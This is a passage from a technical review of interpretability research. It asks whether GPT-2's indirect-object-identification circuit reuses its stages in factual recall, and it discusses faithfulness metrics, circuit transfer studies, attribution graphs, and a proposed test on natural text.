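| "Mary was happy." | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

When the prompt contained one extra "Mary", the model still preferred the right name by average odds of about 8 to 1. Nainani and colleagues call this a clear discrepancy with the algorithm. They also report the model's success as about 89%, but odds of 8 to 1 equal a probability of about 89%, so this figure is probably not comparable with an error rate counted over prompts.

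Both readings are partly right, because repetition matters but can't be the only thing the model uses. If the model only discarded repeated names, the logit difference should fall to about 0, and if repetition did not matter, it should stay near 3.5. It fell about 65% of the way to 0 in Wang and colleagues' test and 39% of the way in the newer one. Neither paper specified in advance how large a fall would count against the algorithm, which left room for both interpretations.

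The model might instead succeed by suppressing the most recently repeated name, which would usually work because the second "John" comes after the extra "Mary" in all these prompts. A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John turned to Mary and gave a drink to" would distinguish the two rules, because the most recently repeated name is the correct answer.

A preliminary test from August 2026 used a smaller change, comparing 128 matched pairs of prompts for GPT-2 small in which the people went either to "Mary Park" or to a neutral place such as "Cedar Park". The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell slightly, from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate token heads responded to the repeat, putting more than half of their attention on the first "Mary". The S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John", although two of them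 shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary".

This fits the view that detecting a repeat is not enough to suppress it, but the evidence is weak. The test measured attention without patching anything, and its 128 pairs came from eight templates and sixteen pairs of names, so they are not independent. "Mary" may also have less effect as part of a place name than as the name of a person in the story.

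### How the circuit outperforms the model

The original circuit did better than the model on both of Nainani and colleagues' new formats, although the algorithm attributed to it should fail there. They traced this to how researchers test the circuit. Because the circuit ties each head to particular token positions, only the second "John" has a route through the duplicate token and induction heads to the end of the sentence. The test replaces everything on other routes with averages, so the circuit never receives the information that "Mary" also occurs twice, and it suppresses only "John".

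Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. The effect is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still does fairly well.

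The researchers then searched for the model's circuit on the new formats. Path patching found the same 26 heads and no important new ones. Restoring ten connections that carry information about the second "Mary" gave the circuit 77% of the model's logit difference, and restoring another ten for the third "Mary" gave it 79% on the longer format. These connections cause the S-inhibition heads to suppress Mary as well, which lowers the circuit's logit difference but makes the circuit match the model better.

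Nainani and colleagues report that the new circuits reuse all the original heads and connections. But the researchers built these circuits only by adding to the original one, so the complete overlap in connections partly results from the method. The path patching is better evidence that the same heads matter.

It is less clear how the model chooses between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 does this, because it attends much more to whichever name comes first. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. But by their own account, strong attention from this head to "Mary" should help the model detect that the name is repeated and suppress it, which would make the model do worse. They leave the details to later work.

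On the prompt "France and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of France is", choosing a position to stand in for the second "John" in the indirect-object prompt could also build an answer into the test. Choosing "Italy" would specify which country the circuit should suppress, while choosing the second "France" would make it suppress the country the question is about. Keeping each head active at every position avoids both problems.

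### Transfer between versions of one task

Rai and colleagues tested transfer within tasks more systematically. They wrote seven versions of IOI, seventeen of entity binding (questions about which object is in which box), five of addition and three of sequence completion (continuing a repeated sequence). The versions differed in complexity (e.g. three people instead of two), syntax (e.g. passive instead of active sentences) or subject matter (e.g. single letters instead of names).

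For each version, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. They then ran it on 200 prompts from another version that differed in the same respect, and counted any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure. Repeating this in up to three models gave 136 pairs.

| Task and model | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
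| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **IOI, all models** | **3** | **14** | **4** |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All tasks** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Transfer was poorer for IOI than for the other tasks. Only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways, and IOI accounts for 4 of the 7 pairs that did not transfer at all. A circuit found on one kind of IOI prompt often fails to match a circuit found on another, so "the IOI circuit" is a less definite object to look for in factual recall.

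Nainani and colleagues found the same heads in every format. This need not contradict Rai and colleagues' result, because Nainani and colleagues added sentences to a familiar template, while Rai and colleagues made larger changes and compared connections, including those to and from MLPs. Even in Nainani and colleagues' study, the original circuit did not match the model on the new formats, because it scored higher than the model. Such a circuit would pass Rai and colleagues' test, which counts only shortfalls as failures.

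The 86 one-way transfers do not imply 86 pairs of different mechanisms, because a small but reliable shortfall counts the same as a large one. Some shortfalls were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Pairs that transferred one way shared about the same proportion of their connections as pairs that transferred both ways, with median Jaccard indices of 0.55 and 0.54. The median was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction.

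### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues' mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, described earlier, shows that a circuit can transfer for the wrong reason. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, but the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

This can happen because the method averages each connection's importance over all the prompts. Suppose connection A has an importance of 10 for addition and 0 for entity binding, while connection B has the reverse. Both average 5 on the mixture, so both enter the circuit if the cutoff is 3. The circuit can then use A for one task and B for the other, so we can't tell from a high score on each task whether the two tasks share a mechanism.

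The connections in the mixed circuit fit this explanation. About 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and methods tested, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. The shared 28% was not enough to make either separate circuit work on the other task.

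A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on varied prompts whether the model uses one mechanism or several. This also applies to a recall dataset that combines capitals, languages and sports. To tell which is the case, a researcher has to find a circuit on each part of the data and run it on the others. Rai and colleagues propose automatically grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by comparing the circuits' scores.

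### Different connections for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* may be evidence against this, because its circuits look different but do the same thing. The researchers studied the task of copying repeated sequences. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a fifth set that followed the natural frequencies. They then extracted three circuits for each set in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

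Circuits for different token-frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the connections specific to one band helped with all bands, which suggests that the circuits carry out the same computation, since otherwise these connections should mainly help with their own band. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which is further evidence that the model processes common and rare tokens in the same way. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results for structure and transfer.

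The paper calls this mismatch "phantom specialization". Because of it, a low overlap in connections between IOI and recall would be weak evidence of different mechanisms. The smallest difference in accuracy that the transfer test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test also did not examine differences between token positions, which matter a great deal in IOI.

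The study does not contradict Rai and colleagues' main argument, which rests on circuits failing to work, not just on their having different connections. The two studies agree where they overlap most. Sequence completion, essentially the same copying task as the study's, was the only task for which all of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions. The result may reflect how models copy sequences more than how circuits behave in general, and it describes IOI less well than any other task in their set.

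### Arithmetic and grammar

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) ran circuits found for one task on prompts for another, and its tasks differ much more. It used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, with 500 pairs of prompts per task. The tasks did not include IOI or recall of capitals, but the controls would be useful for comparing those two. The table gives some of the normalised faithfulness scores for circuits with 2.5% of the connections in Qwen3-8B.

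| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | First operation in a sum | Head word in a sentence | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| First operation in a sum | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Head word in a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

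The first two rows show nearly complete transfer in both directions between sums written in digits and in words, so the circuit does not depend on the vocabulary. The third and fourth tasks test whether the models handle structure the same way in arithmetic and language. In one, the model has to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, and in the other, the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. Neither circuit did well on the other's task, and Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models handle arithmetic and grammar with largely separate circuits.

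Kisako and colleagues also separated calculating a sum from reading it, by asking the models to spell out the same expressions in words. The spelling circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, or 80% of the calculation circuit's score. The calculation circuit scored 0.40 on spelling, only 41% of the spelling circuit's score. The spelling circuit may do well on calculation because spelling includes most of the machinery for arithmetic, or because a circuit that must contain 2.5% of all connections includes many that an easy task does not need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of performance on each task, transfer from spelling declined.

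The agreement circuit's score on the first-operation task has a different explanation. The circuit recovered 0.31, more than half of the 0.57 that the task's own circuit recovered, although choosing between "is" and "are" has little to do with arithmetic. The main test scores only the first token of the answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". When the researchers scored the whole answer, faithfulness fell for most of the grammar circuits, especially this one. Studies of recall often score only the first token too, so they could credit an unrelated circuit with part of the answer.

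Dividing a circuit's score by the score of the target task's own circuit can mislead here too. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit for naming categories (such as "flower" for roses) scored 0.26 on the first-operation task, whose own circuit scored 0.24. The ratio is above 1, although both scores are low. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for pronouns scored 0.94 on subject-verb agreement, close to the full model, but the ratio is only 0.59 because the agreement circuit scored 1.60, above the full model. Kisako and colleagues therefore advise reading these ratios alongside the original scores.

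### From symbols to written reports

In a second October 2026 study, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested a set of heads by removing it instead of running it alone. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and measured how the relative numbers of the two symbols affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They selected eight heads that carried this effect. They then gave the model sixteen written reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other.

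The intact model answered 77.2% of the questions about the written reports correctly. Both states appeared equally often in the reports, so the model could not have succeeded by counting words. Ablating the eight heads found with symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Ablating eight heads selected on the written reports lowered it by 15.2 points. The heads found with symbols therefore matter for the written task, but less than the heads found on that task.

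Li and colleagues point out that the heads might combine evidence in both tasks or might only help to write "yes" or "no". The second possibility is hard to dismiss because heads selected for the answers "various" and "successful" accounted for much of the effect when the model chose between "yes" and "no", but only about half as much when it chose between "cat" and "dog".

The heads that IOI shares with recall of capitals raise the same question, because they too act at the last position and affect the output directly. A useful control would be a prompt that requires copying a city, such as "Paris and Rome are cities. The one that is not Rome is". The answer is a city, as in recall, but it appears in the prompt, as in IOI. If the shared heads mattered only for copying, they should matter here and in IOI, but less in recall. If they mainly helped to write city names, they should matter here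 and in recall, but less in IOI.

In the same study, heads selected on strings in which one symbol came last reproduced 96% of the effect on strings in which it came first, while transfer in the other direction was 13%. The number of heads may explain the difference, since the first set had twelve and the second had one. When Li and colleagues compared sets of eight heads across all the orderings, scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84. A negative score means that the intervention left the result further from the target than it was without the intervention.

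### Whether anyone has swapped IOI and recall circuits

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on every other task. The tasks included indirect-object identification (IOI) and two simple factual-recall tasks about capitals, naming the country for a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming the capital for a country ("Albania, whose capital"). For each task, the paper used the smallest circuit found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

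The circuits for the two capitals tasks worked on each other's prompts, as did those for three versions of the Greater Than task. The circuit for naming categories also worked on both capitals tasks. Hanna and colleagues describe faithfulness between most other pairs as close to zero and do not name IOI as an exception, so the IOI circuit probably did little on the capitals tasks, and vice versa. This is some evidence against component reuse across the whole circuit.

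The test avoids two problems with applying Wang and colleagues' circuit to factual recall. The tested circuit includes MLPs, and its connections apply at every token position, so nobody has to choose an equivalent of the second "John". But as in Merullo and colleagues' test, each capitals prompt mentions only one place, so a suppression stage would have little to suppress.

Hanna and colleagues also give the clearest example of how circuit size affects transfer. The circuit for naming categories scored 0.61 on naming the country for a capital, while the capital circuit scored 0.20 on naming categories. The Jaccard index for their components, 0.58, is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger than the others and had moderate success with subject-verb agreement and gender bias, so its success with capitals need not reflect a special connection to factual recall.

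In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) later repeated the comparison in five larger models. They grouped IOI and recall of capitals with other tasks that require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. On average, circuits for these tasks worked better on one another's tasks than on tasks about linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement. This average covers the whole group, so it does not establish a link between IOI and recall of capitals in particular. The circuits also shared few connections, with a median overlap of 0.11 both within the group and between it and the tasks about linguistic form.

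Other studies that include both tasks address different questions. Merullo and colleagues compared which components the two circuits contain, but this comparison cannot show whether either circuit would work on the other task. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measures how irrelevant or misleading text at the start of a prompt affects IOI and recall, using the same seven types of opening for both. It describes IOI as relying on a structurally distinct circuit, but says this when introducing the tasks, as a reason to include IOI.

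### Reading the possible outcomes

Nobody appears to have run the swap with recall prompts that name two countries and repeat one, which would be a fairer test of the middle stage.

| Result | What it would support | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other task | Both tasks can use the same components and connections | Each circuit is large enough to contain two mechanisms |
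| Only the recall circuit works on both | Recall uses what IOI needs and adds something, such as the lookup | The recall circuit is larger |
| Only the IOI circuit works on both | Recall needs only part of the IOI circuit, such as the movers | The IOI circuit is larger, or the test supplies part of the answer |
| Neither circuit works on the other task | The tasks rely on different connections | The model has several routes for the same computation, and the circuits contain different ones |

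Rai and colleagues interpret one-way transfer as a sign either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. If recall used the IOI stages and also looked up a fact, its circuit should work on IOI, but the IOI circuit should fail on recall because it lacks the lookup. One-way transfer in this direction therefore shouldn't count as a partial failure of the hypothesis that recall uses the IOI stages. If the researcher leaves all the MLPs running in both tests, the lookup is mostly available to either circuit, so the hypothesis predicts transfer in both directions.

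Circuit size can produce the same asymmetry, so the test should compare circuits of equal size, at several sizes. If the recall circuit works on IOI only when it is large, it may include the necessary connections by chance. The recall circuit should also do better on IOI than a circuit of the same size from an unrelated task, such as subject-verb agreement.

Transfer in both directions would be the strongest evidence among these results that the two tasks reuse components. But neither that nor failure in both directions would settle whether the components play the same roles in both tasks, and the same is true of the other faithfulness scores.

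When a circuit from one task fails on the other, we also need to check how well circuits transfer between versions of the same task, for each task, because most of Rai and colleagues' pairs of IOI versions failed in at least one direction. As an invented example, suppose the IOI circuit scores 0.3 on recall, where the recall circuit scores 0.9. If circuits from other IOI templates typically score 0.8 on the original template, the shortfall on recall is unusually large. If they typically score only 0.4, most of the shortfall may come from changing the template, and the failure would be weak evidence that recall uses a different mechanism.

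## Evidence from open-ended text

Nearly all the recall studies so far used templates. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, divided every prompt into a prefix, a subject, a relation and a final token, after which the answer had to appear. In ordinary text, a fact can come up anywhere and in any wording. Consider this invented passage, which continues with "Cairo":

"Egypt and Japan signed the agreement in March. The Egyptian delegation then flew home to"

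The passage names two countries and mentions one of them twice, much as an IOI prompt does with names. But the second mention is "Egyptian", a different token from "Egypt", so heads that match identical tokens may not detect the repeat. In other passages, the second mention might be "it" or "the country".

### Scoring recall without a template

The IOI criteria depend on a mean logit difference, which requires one right token and one wrong one. "Cairo" is a right answer here, but the sentence could also continue with "Egypt", "celebrate" or "a hero's welcome". Counting "Egypt" as correct would mix recall with something close to copying, and the comparison with IOI depends on separating the two.

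Answers longer than one token cause another problem, because a model that has written "Buenos" needs almost no information about Argentina to add "Aires". Scoring only the first token avoids this, but Kisako and colleagues showed in their work on arithmetic that such scoring can credit an unrelated circuit with part of the answer. The passage may also state the fact. If an earlier sentence had said that the talks began in Cairo, a mover head could copy the answer from that sentence.

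| Criterion | What it requires | What is unclear in open text |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A score for the right answer against a wrong one | Which continuations count as right, and how to compare answers of different lengths |
| Faithfulness | Average activations to replace the heads outside the circuit | Which positions to average over, since subjects and relations do not line up |
| Normalised faithfulness | The model's score on a counterfactual prompt | What to change, since the passage has no matched partner |
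| Completeness | Removing the same stage from the circuit and the model | Where the stage acts, if the subject can appear anywhere |
| Minimality | A noticeable change in the average score | Whether to keep a head that is essential to a few passages and irrelevant to the rest |

Even with a counterfactual, the normalised score can become unstable. *Query Circuits* measured it on single questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On one question, the model scored −0.04, the counterfactual −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. Normalised faithfulness was 2.15, because the difference between the model and the counterfactual was so small. On another question, the model did better on the counterfactual than on the question itself. The paper therefore proposes normalised deviation faithfulness:

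NDF = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1)

As before, m(M) is the model's score, m(C) is the circuit's, and m(∅) is the score on the counterfactual. Overshooting lowers NDF as much as undershooting does, so the first circuit scores 0 instead of 2.15. But NDF cannot fall below 0, so there are no negative scores to offset positive ones that arise by chance. Random circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions, so a score of 0.2 may be no better than a random circuit's.

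*Query Circuits* made its counterfactuals by replacing each question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the options. This exposes the connections that relate the question to the options, whereas changing the option labels from letters to numbers, as the MIB benchmark does, mostly exposes connections that match labels. The passage about Egypt has no question or options, so a researcher has to rewrite the passage to make a counterfactual.

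### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a circuit, called an attribution graph, for one arbitrary prompt at a time. The graph's nodes are features, which are more specific than whole heads or MLPs, and its connections show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original was correct with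 at most 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding error nodes, which supply the part of each MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so it would pass the IOI faithfulness test perfectly, but only because the error nodes supply everything the features miss.

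The graph's own scores measure how much of the work the error nodes do. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which computes both scores on 300 conversations of two to six turns, defines them as follows:

- Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
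- Replacement is the share of the paths from the prompt tokens to the output that pass only through features.

Suppose the output "Cairo" gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the word "Egyptian" and half from another error node. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Completeness is higher because it is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error node. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

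In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored almost the same for completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 for replacement. Paths tend to be longer in per-layer graphs, so errors can enter at more points.

| Term | In the IOI study | In an attribution graph |
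|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit performs about as well as the model | The output matches by construction, so researchers test whether changing features has the predicted effects in the original model |
| Completeness | Circuit and model respond alike after losing the same heads | Features and tokens, not error nodes, supply most of the influential input |
| Minimality | Every head matters in some setting | No equivalent, though researchers prune nodes with little influence |
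| Replacement | No equivalent | Most of the influence reaches the output without passing through an error node |

A graph can be complete in the second sense but not the first. Components that take over only when others fail, as the backup name movers do in IOI, contribute little to a normal run, so leaving them out would barely affect the score. The completeness score also depends on how far researchers prune the graph. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the score counts only the features that the method has sorted into groups, so it also depends on the grouping.

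The tests on the original model are closer to the causal evidence for IOI. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. The match was good one layer after an intervention but much worse over many layers.

### What a graph can show about the IOI stages

Because Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns, their graphs show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. They illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" and leaves out the step that matches the second "Aunt" to the first. On an IOI prompt, a graph should therefore show "Mary" reaching the output but miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name-mover heads' queries.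 If a graph for factual recall contains no suppression stage, that is weak evidence that recall lacks one.

Graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss a feature that others have suppressed. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds attention nodes to the graphs, currently for Qwen3-1.7B. These nodes may make the method more useful for comparisons with IOI.

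Cross-layer transcoders can hide the order of steps too. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with one transcoder per layer contained a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also observed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph could not show. This simplification matters because the claim that the circuit's stages recur in factual recall is partly a claim about their order.

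### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped the features by hand and found two routes that lead to features promoting "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and in the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that does not go through Texas.

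They then intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

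The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. Because the prompt never mentions Texas, this is more than the usual single-step recall experiments can show. But the steps do not match the IOI stages. No step in this account detects a repetition or steers attention away from a competing candidate, and the prompt contains only one city, so there is no second candidate to exclude.

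A simpler recall example in *Circuit Tracing* shows something closer to suppression. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while the name activates basketball-related features that raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Ablating either the Jordan features or the sport features greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group of features. This parallel structure agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' additive account. The suppression acts on the output scores instead of changing where a mover head attends.

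The method works on arbitrary prompts, but both examples are short, template-like statements. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. The Dallas result therefore shows that a two-step mechanism can occur, but it doesn't establish how often.

Comparing graphs between passages is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. If the same holds for "Cairo", researchers would have to decide which features in two passages count as the same step before testing whether a graph transfers.

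### Changes of wording

In *Query Circuits*, GPT-4o wrote nine paraphrases of each exam question. The researchers found a circuit from each version and kept the one with the highest NDF on the original question. With 1.3% of the model's connections, the selected circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6. Using the original wording alone, the same method needed 51.7% of the connections to reach that level.

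The best circuit's score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected and evaluated it on the same question. But selection alone does not explain the result. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections, while the circuits that scored 0.6 had 5,000. Circuits for different wordings can also differ. For one IOI prompt, the researchers compared seven circuits of 500 connections, one found from that prompt, one from each of five others and one from the whole dataset. Only 66 connections appeared in all seven.

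Wording mattered less when Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions for tasks in which models grade text. For one task, judging whether one statement follows from another, the circuits found before and after rewording had a Jaccard index of 74.9%. The index was 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data and below 5% for random circuits, so rewording made no more difference than a new sample of examples. But the model was grading text, and the rewording kept the labels that mark each part of the prompt, so the result does not show what happens when a fact appears in free text.

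*AlignSAE* (2025) comes closer to recall, with questions about six attributes of 1,000 invented people. It trained on two question templates and tested on two others with different key words, such as "alma mater" and "university". The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write freer paraphrases but left them out because many were too indirect for GPT-2. Leaving them out is reasonable for a small model, but it removes much of the variation that makes text open-ended.

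Sometimes a new wording prevents recall. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on facts written only as statements retrieved them 0% of the time when the test format was a list and 2.4% of the time when it was a statement ending in a colon. These rates rose to 38.1% and 71.8% when training also presented 5% of the facts in five kinds of request. The test used none of those facts or kinds of request. Presenting the same 5% as paraphrased statements instead gave only 0.3% and 6.2%.

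The models had apparently stored the tested facts but needed training on requests for facts before they could retrieve them. The paper measured only the models' answers and did not examine their circuits, so it cannot show which step failed. But if a recall circuit fails on a new wording, researchers first need to check whether the full model still answers correctly with that wording.

Wording also affects whether a model recalls a memorised answer when the prompt states a different one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeated the study that gave models false capitals, with 31 models and six types of relation. Rephrasing the question could shift the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Unrelated filler text could affect the result in the same way as coherent supporting context. A circuit may therefore fail on longer text because the model has switched from recall to copying.

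There is little evidence about recall in long generated answers, and it mostly concerns behaviour. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that writing out its thinking before answering helps a model mainly by improving access to facts it has already stored. The paper distinguishes this from inferring the answer from related facts and from trying a wider range of answers, which can make at least one attempt correct but cannot make the model consistently correct.

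Stages are harder to find when a model writes out its thinking, because a step can move from the model's activations into the text. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" can read "Texas" from its own output when it names the capital. A circuit traced only from the final answer would then show the model copying "Texas" and miss the earlier recall that produced it.

### A test on natural passages

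A researcher could test the stages on ordinary text without solving all of these problems by using only facts that have a known answer and a clear competing answer.

1. Sample passages that mention two countries and state a fact about one of them, and cut each passage just before the answer. Keep those in which the answer has not appeared earlier and the model prefers it to the equivalent answer for the other country. Report how many passages this removes.
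2. For each passage, write one version that changes the subject and another that changes the relation. Discard the passage if the model does not change its answer as expected.
3. Before examining the heads, write down which role each stage should have, what signal it should pass on, and which intervention should disrupt it.
4. Find a circuit on half of the passages, repeat the search, and keep the connections that most runs select, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. Do this separately for each relation, because a circuit found on a mixture may contain several mechanisms.
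5. Score the circuit on the other half, which should come from different documents and concern different countries.
6. Score random circuits of the same size, with heads from the same layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of factual edits in attribution graphs, includes a similar comparison with randomly drawn nodes.

McDougall and colleagues had an easier task when they measured copy suppression on web text, because the model's predictions showed which token the head should suppress. In factual recall, the researcher has to identify the subject and the rival in every passage. An automatic tool could mark them, but someone should check a sample by hand.

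Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' "proportion explained" divides the average error by the average effect of switching the input, here to a version with the subject swapped. Dividing averages avoids the unstable scores that single passages can give. The researcher should calculate this score for the new circuit, the IOI circuit and a recall circuit found on templates, leaving the MLPs running in each case. If the template circuit does no better than random circuits, we can infer little about open text from the template evidence. If it does well but the IOI circuit does not, the IOI circuit's failure is probably due more to the difference between the tasks than to the change to natural text.

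For the passage about Egypt, the three versions would end as follows.

| Version | Second sentence | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The Egyptian delegation then flew home to" | Cairo |
| Subject swap | "The Japanese delegation then flew home to" | Tokyo |
| Relation swap | "The Egyptian delegation wrote its speeches in" | Arabic |

Suppose the logit difference between "Cairo" and "Tokyo" is 3.0 on the original passage and −2.6 after the subject swap, so the swap changes it by 5.6. The researcher runs each circuit on the original passage, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's output on the subject swap. If the recall circuit from other passages reaches 1.9, it falls 1.1 short of the full model's 3.0 and scores 1 − 1.1/5.6, or 0.80. If random circuits average −1.8, they score 0.14 by the same calculation, so the recall circuit clearly contains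 heads that matter on this passage.

To test for a suppression stage, the researcher would ablate the heads predicted to reduce the movers' attention to "Japan". If the prediction is right, the movers should attend more to "Japan", and the logit difference should fall, say from 3.0 to 1.6. Repeating the ablation with the movers' queries held at their original values should restore most of the difference. If the difference stays at 1.6, the heads affect the answer in another way, such as by lowering the score of "Tokyo" directly.

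The relation swap tests the mover heads. If a head writes "Cairo" in the original passage and "Arabic" after the swap, it is extracting the attribute specified by the relation. If it writes "Egypt" both times, it is carrying the subject to a later component, which has to look up the answer.

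## Whether the stage labels are tested or assumed

Labels such as "movers" and "suppressors" describe what a group of heads does, but faithfulness, completeness and minimality do not depend on the labels. A researcher who knows the IOI circuit can therefore describe a recall circuit in the same words and report good scores for it without having any evidence for the description. Even careful researchers can do this, because several ordinary research practices favour the familiar account.

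### How a familiar account can be imposed

One of these practices is to search backward from the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that researchers identified the early circuits, including the one for IOI, this way. Such a search first reaches the heads that look like movers. Merullo and colleagues also worked backward when they traced the recall of capitals. Meng and colleagues started from the input, by corrupting the subject, and their account starts with MLPs at the subject's last token. Each account is most detailed near where its search began.

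Researchers also name heads by where they attend. Wang and colleagues named the duplicate token and previous token heads this way, but used separate patching experiments to check what signal the detecting heads pass on. In factual recall, attention alone would not be enough to identify what a head does, because a head that attends to "France" from the last position might pass on the country's name, extract "Paris" from it, or lower the score of "France". Lv and colleagues' experiments suggest that GPT-2 small has heads that do each of these.

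Wang and colleagues chose IOI largely because it is a crisp, algorithmic task and therefore easier to interpret. The Colored Objects task closely resembles it, so an overlap between the two is weak evidence about recall from memory. Recall prompts can also resemble IOI prompts, as when they state a false answer. But testing for a suppression stage requires a competing country, and adding one increases the resemblance. A control prompt with the same two countries, but a question that concerns neither, would show which heads respond to the wording alone.

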